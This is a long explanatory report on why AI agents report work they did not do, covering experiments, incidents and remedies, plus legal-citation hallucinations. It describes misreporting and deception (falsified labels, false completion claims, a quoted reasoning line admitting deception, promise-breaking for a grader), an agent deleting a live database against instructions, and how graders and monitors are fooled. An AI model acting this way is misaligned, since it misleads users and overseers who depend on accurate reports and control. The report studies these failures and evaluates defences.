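Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests models for deception, examined a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra over three days. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, GPT-6 Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction. At maximum effort, it mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in about half the samples. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo does not treat the low rates as substantial evidence about the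 model's alignment.

Other results in the card concern rule-breaking rather than honesty about work. For example, OpenAI placed an easier, forbidden target beside some extremely difficult hacking exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. GPT-6 Astra also made fewer false reports, but the drop in cheating could not by itself show that the model had become more truthful, since an agent can follow the rules and still exaggerate what it accomplished.

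### Other developers' models, and a deleted database

In February 2026, Anthropic reported similar behavior in Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed or returned something unexpected during difficult agent tasks. Rates are hard to compare across companies because each developer chooses its own tasks and graders, and outsiders cannot read the raw chain of thought or the private conversations behind OpenAI's figures.

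Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public collection of volunteers' conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, could substitute for OpenAI's own data. They had newer models answer the last message in 100,000 of the conversations and compared the graded results with real ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent data. OpenAI also described a version of the test that included o3 and GPT-5. In that version, the average error on misaligned behavior was a factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the chain of thought and 3.1 when it could not. Outside groups could therefore use the method to compare developers roughly, but it would reveal less about agents because the chats are old and use few tools.

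For deployed agents, the public evidence consists mostly of individual incidents. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his approval, but according to his public posts, it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that Replit's rollback function could not restore the data. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

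Lemkin also reported that the agent had created thousands of records of fictional people and misrepresented the results of software tests. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate development databases from live ones. Details of what the agent wrote come mainly from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, so they are less certain than the deletion, which the company acknowledged.

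The deletion was an unauthorized action, not a fabrication. The misreported tests, if Lemkin's account is right, were fabricated tool actions. The statement about the rollback was a third kind of error, because the agent presented a wrong prediction as fact but did not claim to have tried the rollback. A trace would show that the agent had run no rollback, but not whether one would work. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have given up on data he could recover in one step.

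## Why does an agent report work it did not do?

A model may invent a court case because it lacks knowledge, but when an agent reports a test run it never made, its context usually contains evidence that the run did not happen. Researchers have proposed several other explanations for such reports. A tool may return bad data, the surrounding software may drop part of the record, or a grader may have rewarded the model during training for work that looked finished. These causes can operate together, and the experiments suggest that different causes lead to different false reports.

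### Tools that return something like an answer

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built 30 multi-step tasks on real files, small databases and a local web server, and gave the agent eight tools. In each run, their software broke one chosen call in one of nine ways, from a timeout to a refusal of access. They designed every task with another route to the right answer. Four models went through 2,100 such runs, and a separate model compared each final answer with the correct one. The researchers counted an answer as a fabrication if it asserted wrong or unsupported values, and as an honest failure if it reported that the data was unavailable or stated no result.

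| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 found the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so skill at the task does not determine how a model fails.

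The kind of fault made a larger difference. When the tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication. When the system denied permission, 15.3% ended in fabrication and 78.1% in honest failure. In one run, a truncated read returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 "across all rows". The correct total was $48,750.

To check that the returned content was responsible, the researchers broke the same call in the same tool and changed only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the call returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial. The researchers call the mechanism silent ingestion: the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and builds its answer on it. In 91% of the runs where a fault returned partial or malformed data, the agent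 repeated the call at most once. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7.0% of runs, which is evidence against the idea that fabrication follows many failed attempts.

The type of fault accounted for 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the choice of model for 3.8%, so most of the variation came from something else, such as the particular task, or from chance. The 38.3% also includes cases of careless checking as well as fabrication. The agent that reported the revenue figure had added up the rows it had, and nothing it had received contradicted the words "across all rows". Smyth and colleagues would not call that an overclaim, because their test requires contrary evidence in the agent's context.

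Sethi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions it could answer only by using a tool. Their main analysis covers 688 questions about data in fictional internal systems, such as an account balance or a stock level. They made the model call the right tool and returned an unusable result every time. In 14.1% of cases the reply was dishonest, meaning it gave a fabricated value or a false reason for refusing.

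| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| Status "ok", value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
| Status "ok", garbled value | 23.3% |
| Status "ok", outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Status "ok", needed field missing | 14.0% |
| Status "ok", no data | 8.1% |
| Status "ok", text cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Status "error" (server error or timeout) | 0% |

The highest figure probably overstates the harm, since a reply that gives the balance as "[REDACTED]" counts as a fabrication but would mislead few people. The zero is more useful, since it means the model honestly reported every failure that the tool labeled as a failure.

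Cut-off data led to almost no fabrication in Sethi and colleagues' experiment, where the text stopped before the requested value and left an obvious gap. It was the worst fault in Kaynar and colleagues' tasks, where the remaining rows looked like a complete table. Timeouts led to no fabrication in the single lookups but to fabrication in 14.7% of runs on the longer tasks. An agent several steps into a job has probably collected other material that it can use to put together an answer.

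The agent's instructions matter too. Sethi and colleagues measured a rate of 10.2% when the instructions did not mention tool output and 14.1% when they told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. The researchers also examined the standard instructions of nine agent-building frameworks, and none tells the model what to do when a tool fails. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) suspect the same gap. Messages such as "file not found" often reach the agent as brief remarks on single steps, without clear instructions on how to respond.

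### Software that accepts the report too early

An agent sometimes reports work it did not do because the software never ran the tool it requested. Gurram's harness accepted a final answer even if the same output contained a tool request that had not yet run, and this design caused most of the fabrication. Among the runs Gurram examined for fabrication, there were 469 in which a commercial developer's model was used and no tool ran. In 462 of those, the model had written the tool request and the final answer together. The open model Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% through a standard function-calling interface.

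The models still differed under identical conditions. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported invented results in 38.5% of runs and GPT-4o in none of 50. These rates are minimums, because Gurram's automatic rule missed about a third of the cases that a judge model flagged. The simulated tools did not cause the fabrications. In a separate set of 320 paired tasks, four OpenAI models fabricated results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

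### When the working contradicts the answer

In other cases, the model's own working shows that its report is false. Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, a short program that finds prime factors by trying one divisor after another. They asked for the program's output on 6,340,427, told the model to carry out every step, and asked it to state at the end whether it had skipped any. The program needs more than a thousand divisions to find the first factor.

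According to the visible summary of its reasoning, o3-mini made some quick checks and concluded that 6,340,427 is prime. It then noted that it had skipped steps and decided to tell the user that it had not. The answer was also wrong, because 6,340,427 is 1,861 × 3,407. Halstead and Westover chose this example because the summary was so explicit, but they found that the prompt often produced the same false assurance.

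No tool failed here, and the record that contradicted the report was part of the same response. The case resembles o1-preview's invented recipe links.

An explicit plan to mislead in a model's chain of thought is good evidence that the model had represented the truth, but the absence of such a plan does not show that it hadn't. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to rely more on its chain of thought when solving hard math and coding problems, and measured how faithfully the chain of thought reflected what had produced the answer. Faithfulness rose at first, then leveled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another.

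### Reasoning that the software deletes

Transluce suggested that o3 may sometimes be unable to describe its earlier work truthfully because its chain of thought does not carry over to the next turn. Suppose a model guesses a number and the user then asks how it got that number. The context still contains the number, but not the reasoning that mentioned a guess. Any specific method the model describes would be invented, and the honest reply is that it has no record of how it got the number.

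Deleting the model's earlier reasoning could explain how o3's story about a lost Python session grew as the user kept asking. It does not explain the first claim to have run code, because the model still had its reasoning in context when it made that claim. It also doesn't explain o3-mini's behavior, since Halstead and Westover asked about skipped steps in the original request. Deletion matters less for agents whose tool calls stay in context, because they can consult the calls even if the reasoning between them is gone. A direct test would replay the same conversations with and without the earlier reasoning.

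### Habits from training with tools

Transluce also suggested that false claims of tool use may be a habit from training. If a model trains mostly with a code tool switched on, sentences about running Python will often accompany successful answers. The model may keep writing such sentences after a developer switches the tool off.

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found a related habit, which is that models strongly favor particular tools. They gave six models 300 requests without a list of tools and sampled each model's choice ten times per request. The most frequent choice averaged 61% to 78% of the samples, depending on the model. They then gave two models lists of real tools. When they replaced the right tool with an equivalent under another name, the rate of choosing a wrong or nonexistent tool rose from 22.8%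 to 50.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 19.4% to 47.6% for Qwen 3.5. In a further test, errors became more frequent as the preference grew stronger. These errors are all bad tool calls, which show up as failures in the trace, so the study supports the habit explanation only indirectly.

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) studied a behavior closer to false reporting. The researchers wrote requests, such as a question about the current time in a particular village, that each needed one of 296 tools, and they withheld that tool. A response counted as a hallucination if the model made up the tool or its output. The small model Qwen2.5-7B hallucinated on 34.8% of requests. After reinforcement learning on tool-use tasks, in which it reasoned before acting, it hallucinated on 90.2%.

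That result fits the habit explanation, but another experiment in the same study does not. When the researchers trained the model only on math word problems, without tools, its rate of invented tool use also rose steadily. Training that involves no tools can therefore also encourage a model to invent tool use.

### Rewards that skip the account of the work

Agents also often make false reports when every tool works. Smyth and colleagues asked twelve recent models to review collections of files, for example in a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fit in the models' context, and the researchers did not break any of the tools. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap. Bad data from tools cannot explain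 these results. They are not everyday rates, though, because the researchers designed demanding scenarios, since simpler ones did not reliably draw out the behavior.

One explanation is reinforcement learning, where automated checks may score only the result. Training usually gives the whole episode a single score, then makes everything the agent did in a high-scoring episode more probable. Smyth and colleagues point out that a false sentence in the agent's summary can become more probable this way even though nobody checked it. However, a true sentence would become more probable by the same amount, so a reward that ignores the summary doesn't favor false sentences over true ones.

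A subtler possible cause is what researchers call goal misgeneralization. If the training tasks are short enough that the agent always does the work, its claims to have finished are always true. Training then cannot distinguish a model that reports what it did from one that always reports completion. Their reports differ only later, on a job long enough for the agent to stop early, when the second model still says it finished.

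Yin and colleagues' study partly tests reinforcement learning itself. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B to reason before calling a tool and another to call tools directly, with the same data and reward function.

| Version of the model | Invented tool use when no tool was available | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 0.22 |
| Trained without a reasoning step | 41.4% | 0.28 |
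| Trained with a reasoning step | 90.2% | 0.45 |

The researchers conclude that the increase is associated with the reasoning step more than with reinforcement learning in general. But the last column shows that the version that reasoned also learned far more from the training, which may by itself explain the larger change in its behavior. A fairer comparison would match the two versions by score.

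### Graders and users who cannot check

Training pushes an agent toward false reports when the grader reads its account of the work but can't reliably verify it. Suppose an accepted claim of completion scores 1 point, a false claim scores 0 if the grader catches it, and an honest admission of unfinished work scores *a* points. If the grader catches a false claim with probability *q*, the claim scores 1 − *q* on average, which is higher than the score for honesty whenever *q* is less than 1 − *a*. With *a* = 0.3, the grader would have to catch more than 70% of false claims for honesty to score higher. If admissions score 0, as under right-or-wrong scoring, a false claim scores higher on average unless the grader catches every one.

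According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributes o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

Halstead and Westover proposed a similar cause for o3-mini. OpenAI trained it partly by deliberative alignment, a method for teaching reasoning models to follow written rules. In one stage, a reward model scores the answer without seeing the chain of thought, so it can't always tell whether the answer truthfully describes how the model reached it.

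OpenAI had omitted that stage from o1-preview's training, so Halstead and Westover compared o1-preview with o1, running each of five versions of the factoring prompt about 30 times on each model. According to their table, o1-preview falsely claimed to have followed the procedure in 61 of about 150 trials (40%), and o1 did so in 123 of 150 (82%). The text of their post instead gives 6.7% and 27%. The rate is higher for o1 in both sets of figures, but the two models' training may also have differed in other ways.

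One part of their explanation held up less well. The prompt for o3-mini had included a misleading comment that the number was prime, and the model gave false assurances much less often when they removed it. They infer that a model is more likely to lie when it is confident that the proper procedure would give the same answer. But in the larger test, with the closing question unchanged, o1-preview made false claims in 12 of 30 trials with the comment and 15 of 30 without it.

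Automated graders seem easy to fool. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps whose databases show whether the agent did the work. When agents designed to announce completion failed a task, they still announced completion 75.8% of the time. In these cases the agents had typically read data without changing any, but language models judging the work took their longer, more complex action sequences as signs of success.

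Human graders can make the same mistake. In Gurram's study, three people labeled 100 runs using a reference text that described each task without giving its answer. By majority vote, they accepted eight answers from agents that had run no tool. An automatic score that looked for words from the reference text rated Gemini 2.0 Flash correct in 63.4% of runs, while a check against the trace and the correct tool results gave 5.6%. Training on the automatic score would have rewarded fabrication. A user who reads only an agent's final message is in much the same position as these graders.

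Smyth and colleagues suggest that agents have more incentive to report work they did not do as tasks get harder, because doing the work takes more effort while claiming it still takes little. Advani's results complicate this, since agents falsely reported success more often on easier tasks. Agents there tended to claim completion after a brief look around.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether training makes a model follow its grader in particular. They took snapshots from a reinforcement-learning run of o3 without safety training, then trained two copies of each snapshot further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other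 copy's documents stated the reverse. The models were then given a coding task and had to promise a supervisor never to use a file-editing tool, though keeping the promise meant failing the task. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Snapshot | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot's behavior depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. Its 87% rate was also close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents, so by default it behaved much as if completion were what counted. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

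To rule out a general change in how the model responds to authority, the researchers ran similar tests on harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The influence of the grader's supposed preferences grew during training, though the increase was clear on some kinds of coding task and uncertain on others. The model's choices changed little when the conflict was between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

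In one run, the late snapshot reasoned that the grader would fail an honest admission because the unit tests would not pass. It wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." The model then made the promise and broke it. The researchers chose this transcript as a striking example, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

The experiment is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make honesty depend on the grader. It does not show that this is why the released o3 claimed to have run code. That model had also gone through safety training, and the experiment involved broken promises rather than false reports of finished work.

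### Does reasoning prevent fabrication or cause it?

Yin and colleagues found that training a model to reason made it invent tools more often. But when Kaynar and colleagues removed the chain of thought from their four agents, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, with increases for every model and every type of fault. The share of correct answers hardly moved (45.6% and 45.5%), so the extra fabrications replaced honest failures. Their explanation is that a model that writes out its working has a chance to note that a result looks incomplete before building on it.

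The two results may be compatible, because Kaynar and colleagues changed only whether each model reasoned during the task, while Yin and colleagues changed the models' weights through training. Reasoning training could make a model more inclined to invent tools, and the trained model could still do better when it reasons.

That explains part of the conflict, but Yin and colleagues also switched reasoning on and off at the time of use, in two Qwen3 models with a built-in thinking mode. The models hallucinated more with thinking on, the opposite of Kaynar and colleagues' result. The table converts the published percentages into approximate counts out of 296 requests.

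| Model and test | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no tool available | 12 | 16 |
| Qwen3-32B, no tool available | 15 | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B, only an irrelevant tool available | 107 | 168 |
| Qwen3-32B, only an irrelevant tool available | 138 | 150 |

Only one of the four differences is large, and it comes from the test with an irrelevant tool, where trying to use that tool counts as a hallucination even if the model reports nothing false. There is therefore little evidence that reasoning at the time of use increases false reports. The same table shows that reasoning training need not lead to high hallucination rates. Qwen3-8B invented tools for about 5% of requests with thinking on, compared with 34.8% for the older Qwen2.5-7B, which had no thinking mode.

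The tasks probably explain much of the remaining difference. In Kaynar and colleagues' runs, the tool had usually returned something, and reasoning let the model examine it. In Yin and colleagues' tests, there was no result to examine, so reasoning could only help the model recognize that it lacked the tool or lead it to work out a plausible call and result in detail. The same two outcomes were possible when OpenAI's o3 answered questions about images that nobody had attached.

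## Which remedies have reduced fabrication, and by how much?

Remedies for invented citations can target the person who files the brief or the model that drafts it, or add a check between the two. False reports of tool use usually go straight to the user, so remedies for them target the model or the software around it. Researchers have measured several of these remedies in controlled tests, but the only evidence for court sanctions, the oldest remedy, is the changing number of cases.

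### Sanctions and promises to the court

Judges punish lawyers partly so that others will check their citations, and some have concluded that mild penalties failed. Liu and colleagues quote *Mid Central Operating Engineers Health and Welfare Fund v. HoosierVac*, a February 2025 decision in which an Indiana federal court found that lesser sanctions had been "insufficient to deter the conduct". Heavier penalties followed, and the number of cases kept growing until early 2026, though it might have grown faster without those penalties. But a penalty deters only people who expect a court to notice, and nobody knows how many false citations go unnoticed.

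Several courts have adopted rules that make signing a filing a promise about its citations. Since June 15, 2026, anyone who signs a filing in Florida, including people without a lawyer, has represented that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The accompanying order, the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), bars the state's other courts from imposing their own requirements to disclose AI use, which had varied from court to court.

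The Supreme Court of Texas published a more detailed version on June 26, in *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026). Anyone signing a filing would represent that they had verified it, including that its citations, quotations and holdings "are not fabricated". Before striking a filing or dismissing a case, a judge would have to try lesser sanctions or explain why they would not be enough. The court expected the change to take effect on October 1, after public comment.

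Other promises in the same rules hold only to the best of the signer's knowledge, but the promise about citations has no such limit in either text. A lawyer who sincerely believed a chatbot, as Schwartz said he had, would therefore still break the rule as written. In *Mata*, by contrast, Castel had to find bad faith before he could impose a penalty.

Demir reports that California courts are already required to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output. The State Bar has also proposed requiring lawyers to verify that each cited authority exists and is accurate. Public comment closed in August 2026, and California had not adopted the proposal by October. The federal appeals court in Denver went further in November by requiring human review of every filing that uses AI. Henderson (2026) calls this step unprecedented in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new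 human fact-check rule*.

These rules are too new to judge by results. Charlotin's count of rulings peaked in the first quarter of 2026, before Florida's rule took effect, so the rules did not start the decline. They also require a check that many lawyers skipped even though Rule 11 already required it.

The rules do even less for people who cannot easily check citations. American opinions are in the public domain, but the federal courts' own system charges by the page, commercial databases can bill up to $100 for a query, and the free collections have gaps. Liu and colleagues contrast this with Canada, where the free database CanLII covers every court. A Canadian tribunal could reasonably expect a litigant to run "a simple search on CanLII". The researchers warn that if American courts only raise penalties, people without lawyers may give up on AI altogether.

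### Search tools and legal databases

Retrieval-augmented generation has produced the largest measured reduction in invented sources, as in the Thai test of statute citations. Software searches a legal database and adds the documents it finds to the model's context. The model then writes its answer from those documents and does not have to recall a volume and page number from its weights.

Companies have marketed some legal research tools of this kind as free of hallucinations. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested such tools in a study published in 2025 and, according to Demir, found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. General-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of queries in *Large Legal Fictions*, but the two studies used different questions, so the gap only roughly indicates how much the databases helped.

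Errors remain because finding a document doesn't ensure that the model will describe it correctly. The search may return a case that resembles the question but decided something else, and the model may use it because it has nothing better in its context. Demir tested a similar situation with items that offered no correct holding, and most of the models usually chose a wrong one.

A model can also go wrong when it has the right case. Judges often set out the losing side's argument in full before rejecting it, and an opinion may describe a lower court's ruling before reversing it. A sentence from one of these passages can match the user's question better than the holding does. A model that quotes it as the holding misrepresents the case, even though the quotation is genuine.

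Demir notes that when models verify claims, what they learned in training can also override the text they have been given. In his test, hiding the case names and citations lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 points. The models therefore relied mainly on the passage, but recall still affected some answers.

Courts have begun to see errors from these products. In October 2026 a New York federal court reviewed filings in *Mercante v. Tarzia* whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. UNC Law Library cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals court decision, as an example of hallucination by research systems that use retrieval. Lawyers using a tool backed by a real database have more reason to trust its citations than Schwartz had, but the remaining errors are mostly ones that a quick lookup will not reveal.

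### Software that checks citations

Software might check citations when people do not. To measure how well AI can do this, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called LePhantomCite. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and planted errors in half of them. The errors included nonexistent citations, real citations attached to the wrong case name, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and changed holdings. The researchers also added the 300 answers from *Large Legal Fictions* that they had rechecked in Westlaw. Each AI checker could take up to 30 steps per excerpt to search legal databases and the web.

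As with OpenAI's deception monitor, recall measures how many of the real errors a checker flags, and precision how many of its flags are right. A checker that flagged every citation would have perfect recall and be useless, so researchers often combine the two into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5, working as an agent, had a recall of 84.4% but a precision of 40.8%. Its F1, calculated from those two figures, was 55.0%, closer to the precision.

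| Checker | Recall | Precision | F1 | False alarms per 100 real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reading the excerpt only | 58.2% | 36.9% | 45.2% | about 100 |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% | about 122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as an agent | 66.9% | 16.9% | 27.0% | about 329 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% | about 20 |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the best F1 score, although it missed more than a third of the errors. GPT-5 found more errors, but most of its flags were wrong, and someone has to check every flag.

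False alarms would be a heavier burden with real briefs, because about a quarter of the benchmark's citations contain an error, far more than in most lawyers' work. If a brief had 30 genuine citations and one invented one, and the checkers raised false alarms at the same rate as in the benchmark, GPT-5 would raise roughly 12 and Claude Code about 2. A lawyer using GPT-5 would still have to look up more than a third of the brief's citations.

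Many false alarms come from gaps in the data. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, apparently because it treated a missing record as proof that the case did not exist. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and looked for other evidence on the rest. Gaps also hid real errors. GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, because the page breaks of many opinions are available only in Westlaw and Lexis.

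Better models should help with some of the other failures. More than a third of the errors GPT-5 missed in the categories the researchers examined were still unchecked when it ran out of steps, often after it had repeated a search that had already failed. But the excerpts were short, with a median of two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000.

The benchmark measures detection, so it can't show how many fewer false citations lawyers would file if they used such a checker. The agents did find more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs.

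### Training models to admit failure

The largest published reductions in false reports of tool use followed a change in training. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. OpenAI compared the model with o3 on the same kinds of task, including some coding jobs that were too large to finish.

This method works even when the grader cannot verify an agent's account, because every claim of success on an impossible task is false. An honest admission of failure also earns points, which it would not under right-or-wrong scoring.

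Deceptive answers fell sharply from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, but it is uncertain how much of the fall came from this training, because OpenAI did not report results for an otherwise identical model trained without it.

GPT-5's training on similar tasks probably explains much of why its deceptive answers became five to ten times rarer when tools were broken or images were missing. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, whose unanswerable questions resemble that training less closely. If GPT-5 had simply become more honest in general, its improvement there would probably have been larger.

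The evidence is weaker for coding. The deception rate in coding fell by 64%, about the same as the 65% fall in factual errors in ordinary ChatGPT answers. OpenAI had worked on factual errors separately. A broad improvement between the two models could have produced the whole coding result.

Even after the training, gpt-5-thinking still gave deceptive answers in 9% to 17% of cases on the kinds of task the training targeted. The training also does not directly address agents that could do the job but stop early, as in Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, because a grader cannot assume that every claim of success there is false. Nor did the improvement prevent new problems in later models, as false statements about tools tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

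Punishing dishonest plans in the chain of thought may not reduce dishonest behavior. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which an accidental penalty on written reasoning cut openly discussed shortcuts by 61%, but the report doesn't show that the model took fewer shortcuts.

### Checking reports against the trace

The simplest remedy is an instruction. Kaynar and colleagues added a short clause telling their agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs with a broken tool call, and the share of correct answers hardly changed. The clause helped most when a tool returned an explicit error, such as a denied permission, where fabrication fell from 15% to 6%. When the tool returned only part of the data, fabrication went from 38% to 40%, because an agent that does not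 detect the missing data does not apply the instruction.

The same researchers then added a monitor that uses a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to review the agent's trace. The model starts reviewing once an error has appeared and can send the agent advice after any step. When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor runs checks, most of them in ordinary code.

1. If the answer is a sum, average or count, the code recomputes it from the rows that the tools returned.
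2. The code extracts the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tool outputs. If none appears there, it rejects the answer.
3. If the answer contains no value to check, the agent must restate its result.
4. For the remaining answers, the model judges whether the agent has answered a different question from the one asked.

A rejected answer goes back to the agent with a correction, and the agent can revise it once. The researchers chose code to check the answers because an earlier version, which asked a model whether an answer was fabricated, rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones (39 against 46).

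| Version | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |
| Honesty instruction | 13.7% | 41.4% | 44.9% |
| Monitor without the fourth check | 13.4% | 31.9% | 54.7% |
| Full monitor | 10.8% | 33.0% | 56.3% |

The full monitor removed more than a third of the fabrications and raised the share of correct answers. The instruction mostly turned fabrications into honest failures, while the monitor helped many agents find another way to get the answer.

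The monitor reduced fabrication much less when data was partial, from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of these 324 runs because no error had appeared. If an agent receives only half the rows of a table and adds them up, its answer also agrees with the trace.

The results could be somewhat optimistic for ordinary use, because the monitor's instructions describe how to respond to the types of fault the researchers injected, and a deployed agent may meet others. The monitor also made an average of 6.4 calls to the stronger model per run. However, the results could also understate its performance, because a flaw in the recomputing step made it reject some correct answers.

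Gurram tested a monitor that needs much less compute, using no model and taking about seven microseconds per run. It withholds the answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of tasks answered wrongly fell from 55.8% to 32.8%, but the monitor withheld a third of all answers. Withholding a third at random would have lowered the share to 37.1%. Under Gurram's stricter check of the trace, the monitor did worse than chance. Without the monitor, the model had answered 100 of the 186 withheld tasks wrongly, compared with about 130 expected in a random selection. One reason was that the number check also flagged harmless numbers, such as list numbering and parts of dates. Any remedy that withholds answers needs to be compared with random withholding, since even a useless filter reduces errors if it blocks enough answers.

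Signed tool receipts are meant to catch a model reporting tool calls that never ran. The software that runs a tool signs each result with a secret key that the model does not have. The model can invent a convincing result but cannot produce a valid signature for it, so a program can reject any claimed result that lacks one. Gurram lists such receipts among the closest earlier work on detecting fabricated tool use, but gives no figures for their effect. If one company runs the agent and keeps a reliable log of its tool calls, the log already provides the same evidence. Receipts are more useful when results pass between agents or companies that do not share a log.

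A registry check works earlier, before a call runs. A registry lists an agent's tools and the arguments each one accepts. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) describes a short program that rejects any call to an unlisted tool, and any call with undeclared, missing or invalid arguments. Iyer used adversarial prompts to provoke ten models into 322 faulty calls, and the check rejected all of them. That result was guaranteed, because Iyer classified the calls with the same registry. The more informative finding is that models named a nonexistent tool 34 times when they wrote calls as free text, but only 3 times through an interface that enforced the declared format.

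A registry check turns an invented call into an explicit error, and Sethi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash reported explicit errors honestly. Producing these errors may be the check's main benefit for honest reporting, because neither the registry nor a receipt covers what the agent later writes about its work. For example, the script that GPT-5.6 Sol used to "verify" an equation would have passed the registry check and received a valid receipt, because it did run.

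### Scoring that rewards abstention

A penalty for wrong answers makes abstaining the better choice when a model is unsure. OpenAI tested two of its small reasoning models without web access on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It reports that o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and left about half unanswered. Counting only correct answers puts o4-mini ahead by two points. If each error also loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

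The larger gpt-5-thinking, from the same release as the cautious small model, changed much less. It was wrong on 40% of the questions, compared with 46% for o3, and still answered about 95% of them.

For legal work, Demir proposes scoring a system by k × (wrong citations) + (unnecessary reviews), where k is how many times worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. A review is unnecessary if a person has to check an item although the right holding was available. He then tested a simple form of abstention, in which the system accepts an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a cheap decision model, pplx-decider, chooses the same option, and sends everything else to a person. The table applies his formula to his results, with error rates in percent.

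| | Wrong citations | Unnecessary reviews | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash alone | 18.4 | 3.0 | 21.4 | 95.0 | 187.0 |
| Both models must agree | 9.4 | 12.7 | 22.1 | 59.7 | 106.7 |

Requiring agreement halved the wrong citations, kept nearly all the correct answers and added about 1% to the cost. It is the better choice if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review, which is surely true in a court filing. But the system still cited a wrong holding on nearly one item in ten. With most pairs of models, Demir could reduce that rate to about 2% only by sending more than half the items to a person, so the software would save much less work.

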